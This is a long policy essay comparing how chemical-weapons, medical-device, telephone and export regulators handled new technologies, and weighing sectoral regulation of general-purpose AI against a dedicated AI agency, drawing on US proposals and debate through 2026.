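# Regulating general-purpose technologies through institutions built for specific objects: chemical weapons control, medical device review, telephone regulation and AI

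## Institutions built around objects, and technologies that cross them

Governments have mostly set up regulators to oversee particular kinds of things. One agency approves medicines, another certifies aircraft, a third allocates radio frequencies, and an international inspectorate checks that chemical plants are not making nerve agents. This works fairly well while each thing stays in its own field, but less well when one technology spreads to all of them, as electricity and the computer did and as artificial intelligence (AI) is doing now. Lawmakers then have to decide whether existing bodies can each regulate part of the technology or whether it needs its own regulator. That choice is under debate for AI, but regulators have faced versions of it for decades, and the histories of chemical weapons control, medical device review, telephone regulation and export control show how they fared.

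### General-purpose technologies and general-purpose AI

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. The usual example is electricity, which reached factories, homes and hospitals, got cheaper for decades, and made possible machines that steam could not have run, such as the X-ray machine. An MRI scanner is important but does not qualify, because it is used only in hospitals and laboratories. The further inventions make a general-purpose technology hard to regulate, because users keep finding new uses for it and nobody can list them all in advance.

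A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other people can build it into many different products. The main examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Suppose a hospital doctor asks such a model to read a patient's notes and suggest a diagnosis, a programmer at a bank has it repair payment software, and a chemist uses it to plan the synthesis of a new compound. All three are using the same model, running in the same developer's data centres. The doctor's use may concern a medical device regulator, the programmer's a financial regulator, and the chemist's, if the compound is toxic enough, the people who enforce the chemical weapons treaty. None of those bodies is responsible for the model itself. If the developer changes the model one night, the change reaches the hospital, the bank and the laboratory the next morning.

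### Four bodies and their objects

A regulator or treaty body is an artifact-specific institution if its legal scope, tools and staff expertise all developed around one kind of object. The term overlaps with "sectoral regulator", a body responsible for one industry or area of life, such as medicine, aviation or telephony. Many sectoral regulators are artifact-specific, but a financial regulator is not, because it oversees an industry rather than a particular kind of object.

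The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 member states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections, oversees the destruction of stockpiles and investigates alleged violations. Whether the treaty bans a toxic chemical depends on the purpose for which someone holds it. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, a name unrelated to the term "general-purpose technology".

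In 1976, after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device had injured large numbers of women, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power to review medical devices before sale. The agency's device centre now covers products from tongue depressors to pacemakers. Whether device law applies to a product depends on its "intended use", meaning what its maker says or shows it is for.

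The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate communication by wire and radio across state lines and with foreign countries. In practice, the FCC regulated the Bell telephone monopoly and the broadcasters. It supervised the telephone companies' rates and service and licensed the use of radio frequencies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office in the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civil and military uses. The system dates from the early Cold War, when the United States wanted to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The law also counts the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export").

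### Scope, tools and expertise

An institution's legal scope is what its statute or treaty lets it govern, and it usually depends on a defined term such as "device" or "chemical weapon". Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) describes two opposite ways that new technology strains these definitions, which it calls gaps and overlaps. In a gap, it is unclear whether any existing law applies. In an overlap, several laws apply and it is unclear how to resolve the conflicts between them. The paper's example of an overlap is a John Deere tractor, which now contains so much software that more than ten federal bodies, from the Department of Agriculture to the National Security Agency, arguably have some authority over it.

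A regulatory body's tools are the actions it can take, and each common tool depends on the object having certain features. A list of controlled items requires that experts can describe the items beforehand and that someone will keep the list current. An inspection requires a place to visit and something to see there. Pre-market review, such as the FDA's rule that a company must show a new drug to be safe before selling it, requires a finished product and a moment of sale. A licence requires a holder and a specific act, such as shipping a crate abroad.

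An institution's tools can fail even when its scope is adequate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies of security agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate their control lists, decides by consensus, and critics have accused Russia of blocking updates single-handedly.

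Many of these bodies exist to provide expertise. When the US Congress wanted to address unfair railroad rates, it lacked the economic knowledge to set rates itself, and it doubted that general courts, working case by case, had the competence or the speed. So in 1887 it created a specialist body, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to monitor the industry continuously. This specialisation becomes a limit when the object changes. Crootof and Ard point out that the US road safety regulator's knowledge of roads does not make it expert in robotics, although self-driving cars require both.

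A regulator's expertise, tools and scope change at different speeds. An agency with enough money can hire machine-learning engineers without a change in the law. New procedures take longer and often require formal rulemaking. Scope is the hardest to change because it takes a legislature, a treaty amendment or a court willing to interpret an old term broadly. A regulator can therefore understand a new technology well and still lack the power to act on it.

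### Technology-neutral rules

Lawmakers who expect technology to change often try to write technology-neutral rules, which describe conduct or a result and leave the means open. For example, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. US copyright law similarly covers copying "by any method now known or later developed".

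Rules can be more or less technology-neutral, as Crootof and Ard illustrate with a park. A rule can forbid AK-47s in the park, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each broader version covers more future inventions but makes it less clear to visitors what is forbidden. It also shifts power from the legislature to whoever interprets the rule, whether a judge, an agency or the regulated company's own lawyers. Airbnb, for instance, has fought limits on short-term lets by invoking a US statute that courts understand as a protection for online speech.

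Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses car brakes to show why careful drafting cannot make a law proof against the future. A rule that every vehicle must have anti-lock brakes discriminates against other brakes that work as well. The drafter can treat all existing brakes fairly by requiring instead that every vehicle stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. But a newly invented car with mediocre brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits would break this rule while serving its purpose, which is to save lives. The drafter can then require only that vehicles avoid harmful collisions, but a stranger invention will defeat that version too. No invention can outdate the most general rule, "All must act so as to preserve human life", but it gives car makers no guidance.

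Her advice is to write the statute as generally as possible while still giving it some practical effect, and to leave the details to an expert agency that can revise them faster than a legislature can. She concedes that this only moves the problem to the agency. An agency with power over the safety of "vehicles" has no authority over travel by any other means, and it has little power to settle doubts about its own jurisdiction. Part of her case has also weakened, because it relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. American agencies can still update their own rules, but they have much less room to apply an old statute to something new and expect a court to defer to them.

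### When law falls out of step

Complaints that the law cannot keep up with technology go back at least to the railways. In the best-known version, the internet activist John Perry Barlow wrote that law adapts at a pace "second only to geology" while technology lunges ahead, and that this mismatch is permanent. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection I*, quote him but warn against overstating the problem. A new technology rarely arrives in a complete legal void. Some safety rules will apply before anyone sells it, and general doctrines such as product liability and informed consent will protect at least some of the people it injures. Crootof and Ard likewise hold that most existing law can apply to most new technologies most of the time.

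*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes this much further. It argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting special-purpose rules entrench established firms and prove brittle, while the common law already provides general tools. This is a serious argument against hurried statutes, but it is weaker where a harm is irreversible or slow to appear, since the common law mostly works by making someone pay after the damage is done. Crootof and Ard raise the same objection to any policy of waiting for harms to emerge.

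Bennett Moses sorts complaints that law has fallen behind into four kinds. A new activity may need a law of its own, existing law may be unclear about it, existing law may cover things it should leave alone or miss things it should cover, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Radio is an example of the last. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only way to stop two stations from interfering with each other was to put them on separate frequencies, so the law gave out exclusive rights to frequencies. Techniques dating from the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency without interference. Preventing interference was still a good aim, but exclusive rights were no longer the only way to achieve it.

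Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, describes a further problem that particularly affects existing regulators. He calls it regulatory disruption, which occurs when a new product falls within an agency's jurisdiction but fits badly with its existing framework. Tim Wu had argued that agencies should respond with what he called threats, such as guidance documents and warning letters, rather than binding rules, because threats are flexible and easy to correct. Cortez replies that threats become outdated. As evidence, he contrasts the FDA, which took a soft position on computerised medical devices in the late 1980s and left it in place through a computer revolution, with the FCC, which began with threats over internet access and soon turned them into binding rules. This comparison of two agencies shows that a provisional policy can become entrenched through neglect, but not how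 often that happens.

Timing is difficult whichever instrument a regulator picks. Around 1980, David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time the harm is plain, the economy depends on the technology so much that controlling it is extremely hard. Crootof and Ard give an example of each problem. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole new treaty regimes for weather modification, a technology that never materialised. Governments waited to regulate internet-connected appliances and voting machines, and many of these devices are now open to hacking because nobody wants to pay to replace them.

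The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the task of keeping rules matched to a technology "regulatory connection". In *Regulatory connection II* (2012), he and Goodwin describe two routes. Regulators can start with hard law and soften it through neutral drafting, delegated powers and courts that read statutes by their purpose, or they can start with self-regulation and add some public control. Both routes trade flexibility against predictability, and neither is guaranteed to work. Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, a paper for the UK's legal services regulator, gives an example of successful soft law. A code agreed between the government and the insurance industry limits how insurers may use genetic test results, and by 2019 it had reached its sixth version. The example is narrow, since it covers one industry and one kind of information.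 Brownsword also notes that sectoral regulators depend on laws they do not write, such as data protection law, so even a diligent regulator can fall behind a technology when the legislature has not kept those laws up to date.

### Earlier comparisons

Two studies from 2024 drew lessons for AI from other regulatory regimes. In one, Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START nuclear arms treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They described each one's purpose, core powers and decision-making, along with a case of non-compliance. Their firmest lesson concerns verification, and it rests mainly on the contrast between the IAEA and the OPCW, which can inspect, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which cannot. They also found that the two inspecting bodies help members with peaceful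 nuclear energy or peaceful chemistry in return. Concerns about secrecy can hinder verification, as when the United States rejected a proposed method for biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information.

Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, using case studies commissioned from experts. They concluded that AI regulation needs independent institutions with statutory powers and adequate funding, and that requiring a safety regulator to promote innovation or competitiveness as well can compromise safety without much public benefit. They favour monitoring AI systems after release, partly because good performance in one setting is weak evidence of good performance in another. This concern applies directly to a model used in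 both a hospital and a bank. They also stress that each of the UK regimes developed over time in response to mounting harm, which they take as a reason to set up an AI authority early and adjust it later.

Both studies are mostly about how to design something new. Neither has a case-study question about how an existing body coped with a technology its founders had not planned for. Wasil and colleagues come closest, noting that New START has had to adapt to hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention to advances in synthetic biology.

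## The case for relying on existing sectoral regulators

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified, several participants favoured a new federal agency that would license the most powerful models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified, and a week later she argued in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* that Congress should focus on "making every agency an AI agency". Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argued against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which the Federalist Society also published. In 2024 Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a related case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*.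 All five prefer using existing agencies to creating a new one, though they disagree about how much those agencies should do.

### Where harm happens and who understands it

Montgomery argues that AI does its damage "at the point where it touches people", so rules should apply to particular uses, an approach she calls precision regulation. The road safety regulator would handle self-driving cars because it already knows how to regulate cars. Similarly, the Federal Railroad Administration has knowledge of railways that a new AI agency would lack.

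Chilson and Thierer turn this into a test for creating any agency. Congress delegates power to get specialised knowledge, so a new agency must supply knowledge that nobody else has. They accept that AI has a common technical core and that collecting that expertise in one place may have some advantage. But judging whether a use is acceptable takes industry-specific knowledge. An error rate that is acceptable in a music service would be intolerable in a train's brakes. Dozens of agencies already have this knowledge, they argue, and moving it into a single agency would add little or nothing.

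Corrigan and Daniels add that teaching many subject experts how AI works is easier than teaching AI experts the details of every field. They offer no evidence for this, but it is plausible in cases such as a hospital doctor asking a model for a diagnosis. A reviewer who knows how often doctors miss a disease can learn to read a model's test results faster than an engineer can learn medicine. The claim is weaker when a fault in the model itself affects hospitals and banks at once, because neither regulator specialises in such faults.

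### Law that already applies

The first advantage Corrigan and Daniels list is speed. Companies are adding AI to products now, and an agency with a suitable statute can respond without waiting for Congress. Their example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible by law for minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, whether or not a cockpit instrument contains a neural network. In a separate report, they found the FAA's powers flexible enough to cover AI in onboard systems and air traffic control, and they expect most regulators that check their own powers to reach the same conclusion.

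Aviation is an easy case, though, because the FAA certifies aircraft before they fly, so AI on a plane is part of an object the agency already examines. A general-purpose assistant on a phone is not part of an object examined in this way. Chilson and Thierer point to other powers, such as the authority of the FDA and the road safety regulator to take unsafe products off the market, and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. They also count 2.1 million civilian federal workers and more than 430 federal departments, but those figures show the government's size and are weak evidence of how well it understands machine learning.

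Corrigan and Daniels wrote before the 2024 election that Congress would not move a comprehensive AI package until the following year at the earliest. In August 2026 no federal framework had yet left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Anyone who decided in 2023 to wait for a statute before acting would still be waiting. Meanwhile, according to the law firm Proskauer, the Federal Trade Commission has preferred to pursue AI fraud and deception under the laws it already has.

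The end of *Chevron* deference complicates the argument. Corrigan and Daniels admit that its effect on different agencies is unclear, but they think it may make using existing powers more practical, since opponents could also challenge a new regulatory process in court. That reasoning applies well to the FAA, whose statute covers the aircraft whatever is inside it, but much less well to an agency that must interpret an old statutory term broadly to reach AI. Congress, by contrast, would presumably write a new body's statute with AI in mind.

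### A regulator for the whole economy

Chilson and Thierer argue that because AI has uses in every industry, an agency with jurisdiction over all of them would be "an economy-wide regulator". They say it would become a "shadow legislator", doing the work of Congress and of parts of dozens of other agencies. They add that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software and computers, and that common law, consumer protection law, competition law and rules for particular applications have governed them instead.

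This is a strong objection to an agency that would regulate every use of AI. It is a much weaker objection to a body that would supervise only the developers of the most capable models and leave hospitals and railways to their present regulators. Some of the licensing ideas at the 2023 hearing were of this narrower kind.

Chilson and Thierer also warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. They think the risk is highest in agencies that write rules for one industry, because the agency and the established firms both want to avoid disruption. Leading AI companies would help design the first rules and could use them to raise costs for smaller rivals and open-source developers. But many existing regulators also write rules for one industry. AI companies would probably be less likely to capture the FDA, where they are one interest among many, than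 an agency that regulated only them, but the FDA could still be captured by the medical industry.

### The Telecommunications Act as a lesson

Much of the evidence that a new agency would freeze its industry comes from telephone regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to competition by removing legal barriers to entry and ordering local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals at regulated prices. In July 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published a set of essays on the Act's lessons. The editor, Jamison (2026), argues in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* that removing the barriers worked and that the leasing rules mostly failed. Firms that relied on leased lines often grew quickly and then disappeared after years of litigation. Mobile service, which the Act left largely unregulated, became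 the main way most Americans communicate.

He thinks this happened because Congress wrote rules for categories of business, such as local and long-distance calling, that digital technology was already erasing. He expects an AI commission to repeat the mistake by writing rules that "freeze in time" industries that would otherwise change fast.

In his chapter in Jamison's volume, Thierer points out that three of the FCC's most important orders on network sharing came to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes, and that nationwide wireless and fibre networks soon made the distinction between local and long-distance calls meaningless. The agency also spent years on the merger of AOL and Time Warner, imposing conditions on dial-up internet access and instant messaging, but broadband and social networks then overtook the combined company. Some rules outlasted the technologies they covered, and the FCC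 dropped its Morse code regulations only in 2007 and its rules on telegraphs and phone booths only in 2025. Thierer thinks the best thing about the Act was that it left some things alone, including online services and personal computers. He wants Congress to stop the FCC from becoming a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission", either by cutting its powers sharply or by abolishing it.

Neither Thierer's lesson nor Jamison's quite supports the sectoral view. Thierer warns that an existing regulator might extend its reach to AI, which is roughly what "every agency an AI agency" would invite. Jamison goes further and warns against regulating AI by "model type, use case, or industry", while Montgomery wants to regulate by the last two. If Jamison is right, dividing AI among the FDA, the FAA and other agencies would also preserve boundaries that the technology is about to blur.

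The history is also harder to interpret than their chapters suggest. John Mayo, an economist who wrote another chapter and is sympathetic to deregulation, thinks that isolating the Act's effects is "difficult, if not impossible", because mobile phones and the internet transformed the industry at the same time. Mobile service is a contested example. Ruth Milkman, a former legal adviser at the FCC, said at the event behind the volume that the agency's rules had promoted wireless competition. She cited limits on how much spectrum a company could hold, rules that let mobile networks connect to the existing telephone system, and the requirement that customers could keep their numbers when they changed carrier. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, reaches the opposite conclusion to Jamison and wants an AI commission.

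### Enforcement or restraint

Opponents of a new agency can differ widely in what they want from existing regulators. Under Corrigan and Daniels's approach, if hospitals started using a general-purpose model to suggest diagnoses, health regulators would work out which of their powers cover it, overhaul their testing procedures and hire people able to run the tests. They would ask Congress for targeted new powers where the existing ones fell short.

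Chilson and Thierer want the regulators to ask first whether reputation, market pressure or private codes of conduct already control the risk, and to act where a high risk remains. They oppose mandatory audits and impact assessments, partly because developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before anyone finished it. They also think auditing an algorithm is inherently subjective, because there is no scientifically correct way to rank privacy, accuracy and security against each other. But agencies that review the safety of cars or medicines routinely make similar trade-offs, so this objection, if sound, would also count against much ordinary regulation.

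Montgomery, whose slogan for relying on existing agencies is the best known, advocates active enforcement. She wants Congress to give the agencies more resources for AI expertise and to charter a new AI Center of Competence, which would advise them but not regulate anyone. She also wants a new national privacy or AI law requiring transparency whenever AI influences a consequential decision about a person.

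### The White House recommendations of March 2026

The Trump administration took up this argument in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations to Congress released on March 20, 2026. The framework followed a December 2025 executive order and, unlike the administration's earlier AI strategy documents, asked for specific legislation, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. It advises Congress against setting up a new federal body to write rules for AI, and prefers to rely on industry-led standards and on existing regulators that already know their fields.

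The wording leans towards restraint. The White House wanted Congress to support the "development and deployment" of AI applications through these regulators, and put the request in a section on removing barriers to innovation. It did not ask for the extra staff or new testing procedures that Corrigan and Daniels consider necessary. Davies and Smakman's warning about safety regulators that must also promote innovation applies here. Lawyers at McGuireWoods pointed out in *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* that the recommendations also leave open how existing agencies should coordinate enforcement.

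The White House also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and plan for the risks. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. If Congress enacted all of this, no state or federal civilian regulator would have a specific mandate over how companies build and test general-purpose models.

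The administration's position soon shifted. In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In July the White House was reviewing a plan for a new watchdog. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and polices US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The new body would report to the SEC, and Trump had not yet reviewed the idea, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating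 FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear, according to Claims Journal (2026). By then Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy were advising on how to design the regulator in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, which had also published Corrigan and Daniels.

In September Trump promised an "AI Force" and pledged not to hinder the industry, while pointing to the existing justice system (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He also set up a task force on AI policy. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi (2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*) that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, though it was too early to know. Kupor wants to avoid a fixed statute for a reason similar to Jamison's, that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once. The task force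 has 120 days, so its advice is due in early 2027. In the meantime the Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These reviews cover the models themselves rather than their use in one industry, so they already go beyond a purely sectoral system.

### What the view needs to be true

The sectoral approach depends on every serious harm passing through a use that some agency supervises. That is true of hospitals and banks, but much less clearly true of a person at home who uses a model to plan the synthesis of a poison, because that person holds no licence and files no application. The model's developer may be the only company able to intervene beforehand. Corrigan and Daniels accept that some applications probably fall outside existing powers and may need new statutes, so the dispute is partly about how many such applications there are and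 how dangerous they are.

Relying on existing regulators also requires that old legal definitions be broad enough to cover new technologies, and that courts accept that reading. The evidence on this has to come from agencies that have tried it, and the FAA's statute is unusually easy to extend.

Agencies also need technical competence, and dozens of them would have to acquire it at about the same time while competing with AI companies for the same people. Montgomery's advisory centre could help. Without something like it, each agency might end up testing the same model separately. If a developer changed the model overnight, the FDA might see a few odd diagnoses and a financial regulator a few odd payments, but nobody would be responsible for connecting the two.

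The case for restraint assumes that markets and lawsuits can correct mistakes before the damage becomes permanent, and the case for enforcement assumes that agencies will use their powers, which depends on their budgets and on the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that no AI regulator could be independent, because the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. He concludes that private standard-setters and auditors should regulate AI instead. But the ruling affects old agencies as much as new ones. A president who wanted AI left alone could tell the heads of the FDA, the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to hold back, so spreading responsibility among them would offer little protection.

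## The case for a body that governs general-purpose AI itself

No American official has a legal duty to assess a general-purpose model before its release, since the Commerce Department's reviews are formally voluntary. Several proposals would assign that duty. Some would create a commission with broad authority over the AI industry, and others would create an agency to test for a few grave risks. The most modest would leave decisions with existing regulators and give them a shared technical centre.

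### Wheeler and a national policy

In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, accepts that existing agencies can pursue AI-assisted scams and hiring discrimination under laws they already enforce. But he doubts that they can deal with the privacy and competition abuses that online platforms have got away with for twenty years, or with unforeseen harms from the models themselves.

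Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that when the FTC, the FCC and the SEC each act on AI in their own fields, the result "should not be confused with establishing a national policy". The lack of a national policy matters little if the railway and banking regulators settle on different error rates. It matters more when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that can plan the synthesis of a poison, because that single decision affects every user and no sector's regulator is in a position to make it.

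Wheeler wants the new agency to regulate differently from the old FCC. It would pick a problem, set a deadline and publish its own analysis with possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct, which the agency could edit line by line, approve and enforce. His models are FINRA and the North American electricity reliability body, which Congress created after a series of blackouts and which writes industry standards under federal supervision. The Trump administration had told Congress not to create an AI rulemaking body, but in July 2026 it was considering a watchdog that would also rely on industry input, according to Claims Journal. Under Wheeler's design, companies may write codes that suit themselves. To guard against this, he would have the agency define the problem first and decide the final text, which helps only if its staff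 can tell a weak code from a strong one.

### Hundt's commission

Reed Hundt bases his proposal on his time at the FCC. In his chapter of Jamison's volume, he describes how a rather sleepy agency became central to the Clinton administration's technology policy after 1993. About a fifth of the staff left, and he hired 400 people, including economists and game theorists. They designed auctions for mobile phone spectrum that capped how much any company could buy in one market, and in the largest early auction 18 bidders paid about $7 billion for 99 licences. Hundt also asked Congress to write deadlines into the 1996 Act, because lobbying tends to slow a commission with several members. By May 1997 the FCC had finished what the Act required, which he thinks was two or three years sooner than the industry expected.

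He wants a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission on the same pattern and gives nine reasons for it, including mass unemployment, an investment bust, market concentration, electricity for data centres and competition with China. Only his first reason, engineered viruses and AI that escapes human control, is mainly about the danger of the models themselves. A body responsible for all nine would come close to the economy-wide regulator that Chilson and Thierer fear.

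Hundt's history also supports the opposing case more than he acknowledges. The FCC needed new staff and new powers when he arrived, but it was already sixty years old, and he argues that no comparable institution is available for AI. His account is therefore good evidence that Congress can renew an old regulator with a new statute, but weaker evidence about a commission built from nothing. The FCC was a capable regulator with a broad view of its industry, yet Hundt acknowledges that it missed problems, above all the rise of social media under a legal immunity. He now thinks Congress should have repealed that immunity or paired it with FCC power over algorithms.

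His FCC was also independent of the president. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would like the same for a five-member AI commission, but in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) he doubts that Congress can still create an independent one after the Supreme Court's recent rulings. His fallback is for the president to promise publicly not to fire commissioners without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

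### Permission before release

The licensing agency that Altman proposed at the 2023 Senate hearing could also have revoked a developer's licence. Wheeler wants an agency but was wary of licences because they protect whoever already holds one.

The idea has since reached Congress in several forms. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and would forbid anyone to deploy one without complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which partly answers Thierer's complaint about rules that outlive their technology. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would ban superintelligence,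 pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval for each deployment. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

The most detailed proposal is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules were premature because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic later backed state laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wants a regulator modelled on the FAA, with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

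The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could speed up any of these. An independent evaluator would see their unredacted reports and most capable models, and publish its own assessment. A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

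Anthropic suggests several ways to keep that agency from abusing its power. It could act only if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own opinion of the danger. It might also have to sue for each remedy, though in emergencies it could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

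These limits are a serious answer to the fear of a politicised regulator, but they weaken the comparison with the FAA, which certifies aircraft itself. If every assessment wrongly passed a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, however good its own engineers were. Anthropic expects companies to look for lenient evaluators and suggests that government rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. But it offers the limits as options, so a legislature could adopt the blocking power without them.

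A milder scheme would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release its model anyway. Experts commenting on the scheme in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that it would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing.

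Any review before release also misses problems that appear afterward. The legal scholar Daniel Ho, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants the government to collect reports of harm after release as well as test beforehand. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. Experts at the Institute for Security and Technology warn that it will be hard to define which incidents count, because four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which ones must be reported.

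The bipartisan effort in the House has so far favoured milder options. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and a licensing scheme, according to Nextgov, but the scheme would license the auditors who check developers' transparency, not the models. In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to committee on July 23.

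### A hub for the existing regulators

Many people who want central expertise do not want a central regulator. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. Its report lists sector-specific accountability with "cross-sectoral horizontal capacity" among the points on which commenters largely agreed. In this hub-and-spoke model, sectoral regulators, the spokes, oversee uses of AI, while a central body, the hub, supplies technical expertise and common rules. The FDA would still decide whether a diagnostic tool was good enough for hospitals. The hub would test the underlying model once for all of the regulators and could trace faults in different sectors back to the same change in that model.

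The economist Anton Korinek favours a stronger version of the agency, with its own enforcement powers. MacCarthy (2023) explains in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* that supporters of such an agency think it would need exceptional skill in machine learning but not necessarily expertise in any industry. This is a good reply to Chilson and Thierer's test that a new agency must offer knowledge nobody else has, because few civil servants anywhere know how to find out what a new model can do.

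Mark MacCarthy, writing for Lawfare, wants a new digital regulator for social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app infrastructure and advertising technology. He does not want it to supervise companies such as OpenAI as makers of general-purpose AI, and he leaves open whether another agency should. The regulator would step in if sellers on a marketplace used AI to collude on prices. If AI-generated falsehoods flooded a social network, it would make the network assess and reduce the risk. MacCarthy argues that regulating competition, privacy and online speech is a different job from judging models, whereas Wheeler would give both jobs to one body.

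In one of MacCarthy's examples, a regulator with a limited mandate had real power over a general-purpose AI provider. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT off the Italian market until OpenAI had dealt with its privacy demands. But that power came from privacy law, which would have been little use against a model that helped someone make a poison.

*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compares three places to put the hub. A standalone agency is best placed to catch issues that fall between departments, but it is slow and costly to set up. An office inside an existing department is cheaper but may adopt that department's narrow outlook. A White House unit would be neutral among departments but could not regulate anyone directly. This would be the weakest version of the hub-and-spoke model, because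 the hub could find a fault in an AI model but could not make the developer fix it.

Amodei takes the unusual position that a strong central body should govern AI models while sector agencies regulate more lightly. He worries more that agencies such as the FDA will delay the discoveries AI makes possible than that they will miss dangers. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the system, and he expects many more of them.

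### An "FDA for AI" and its critics

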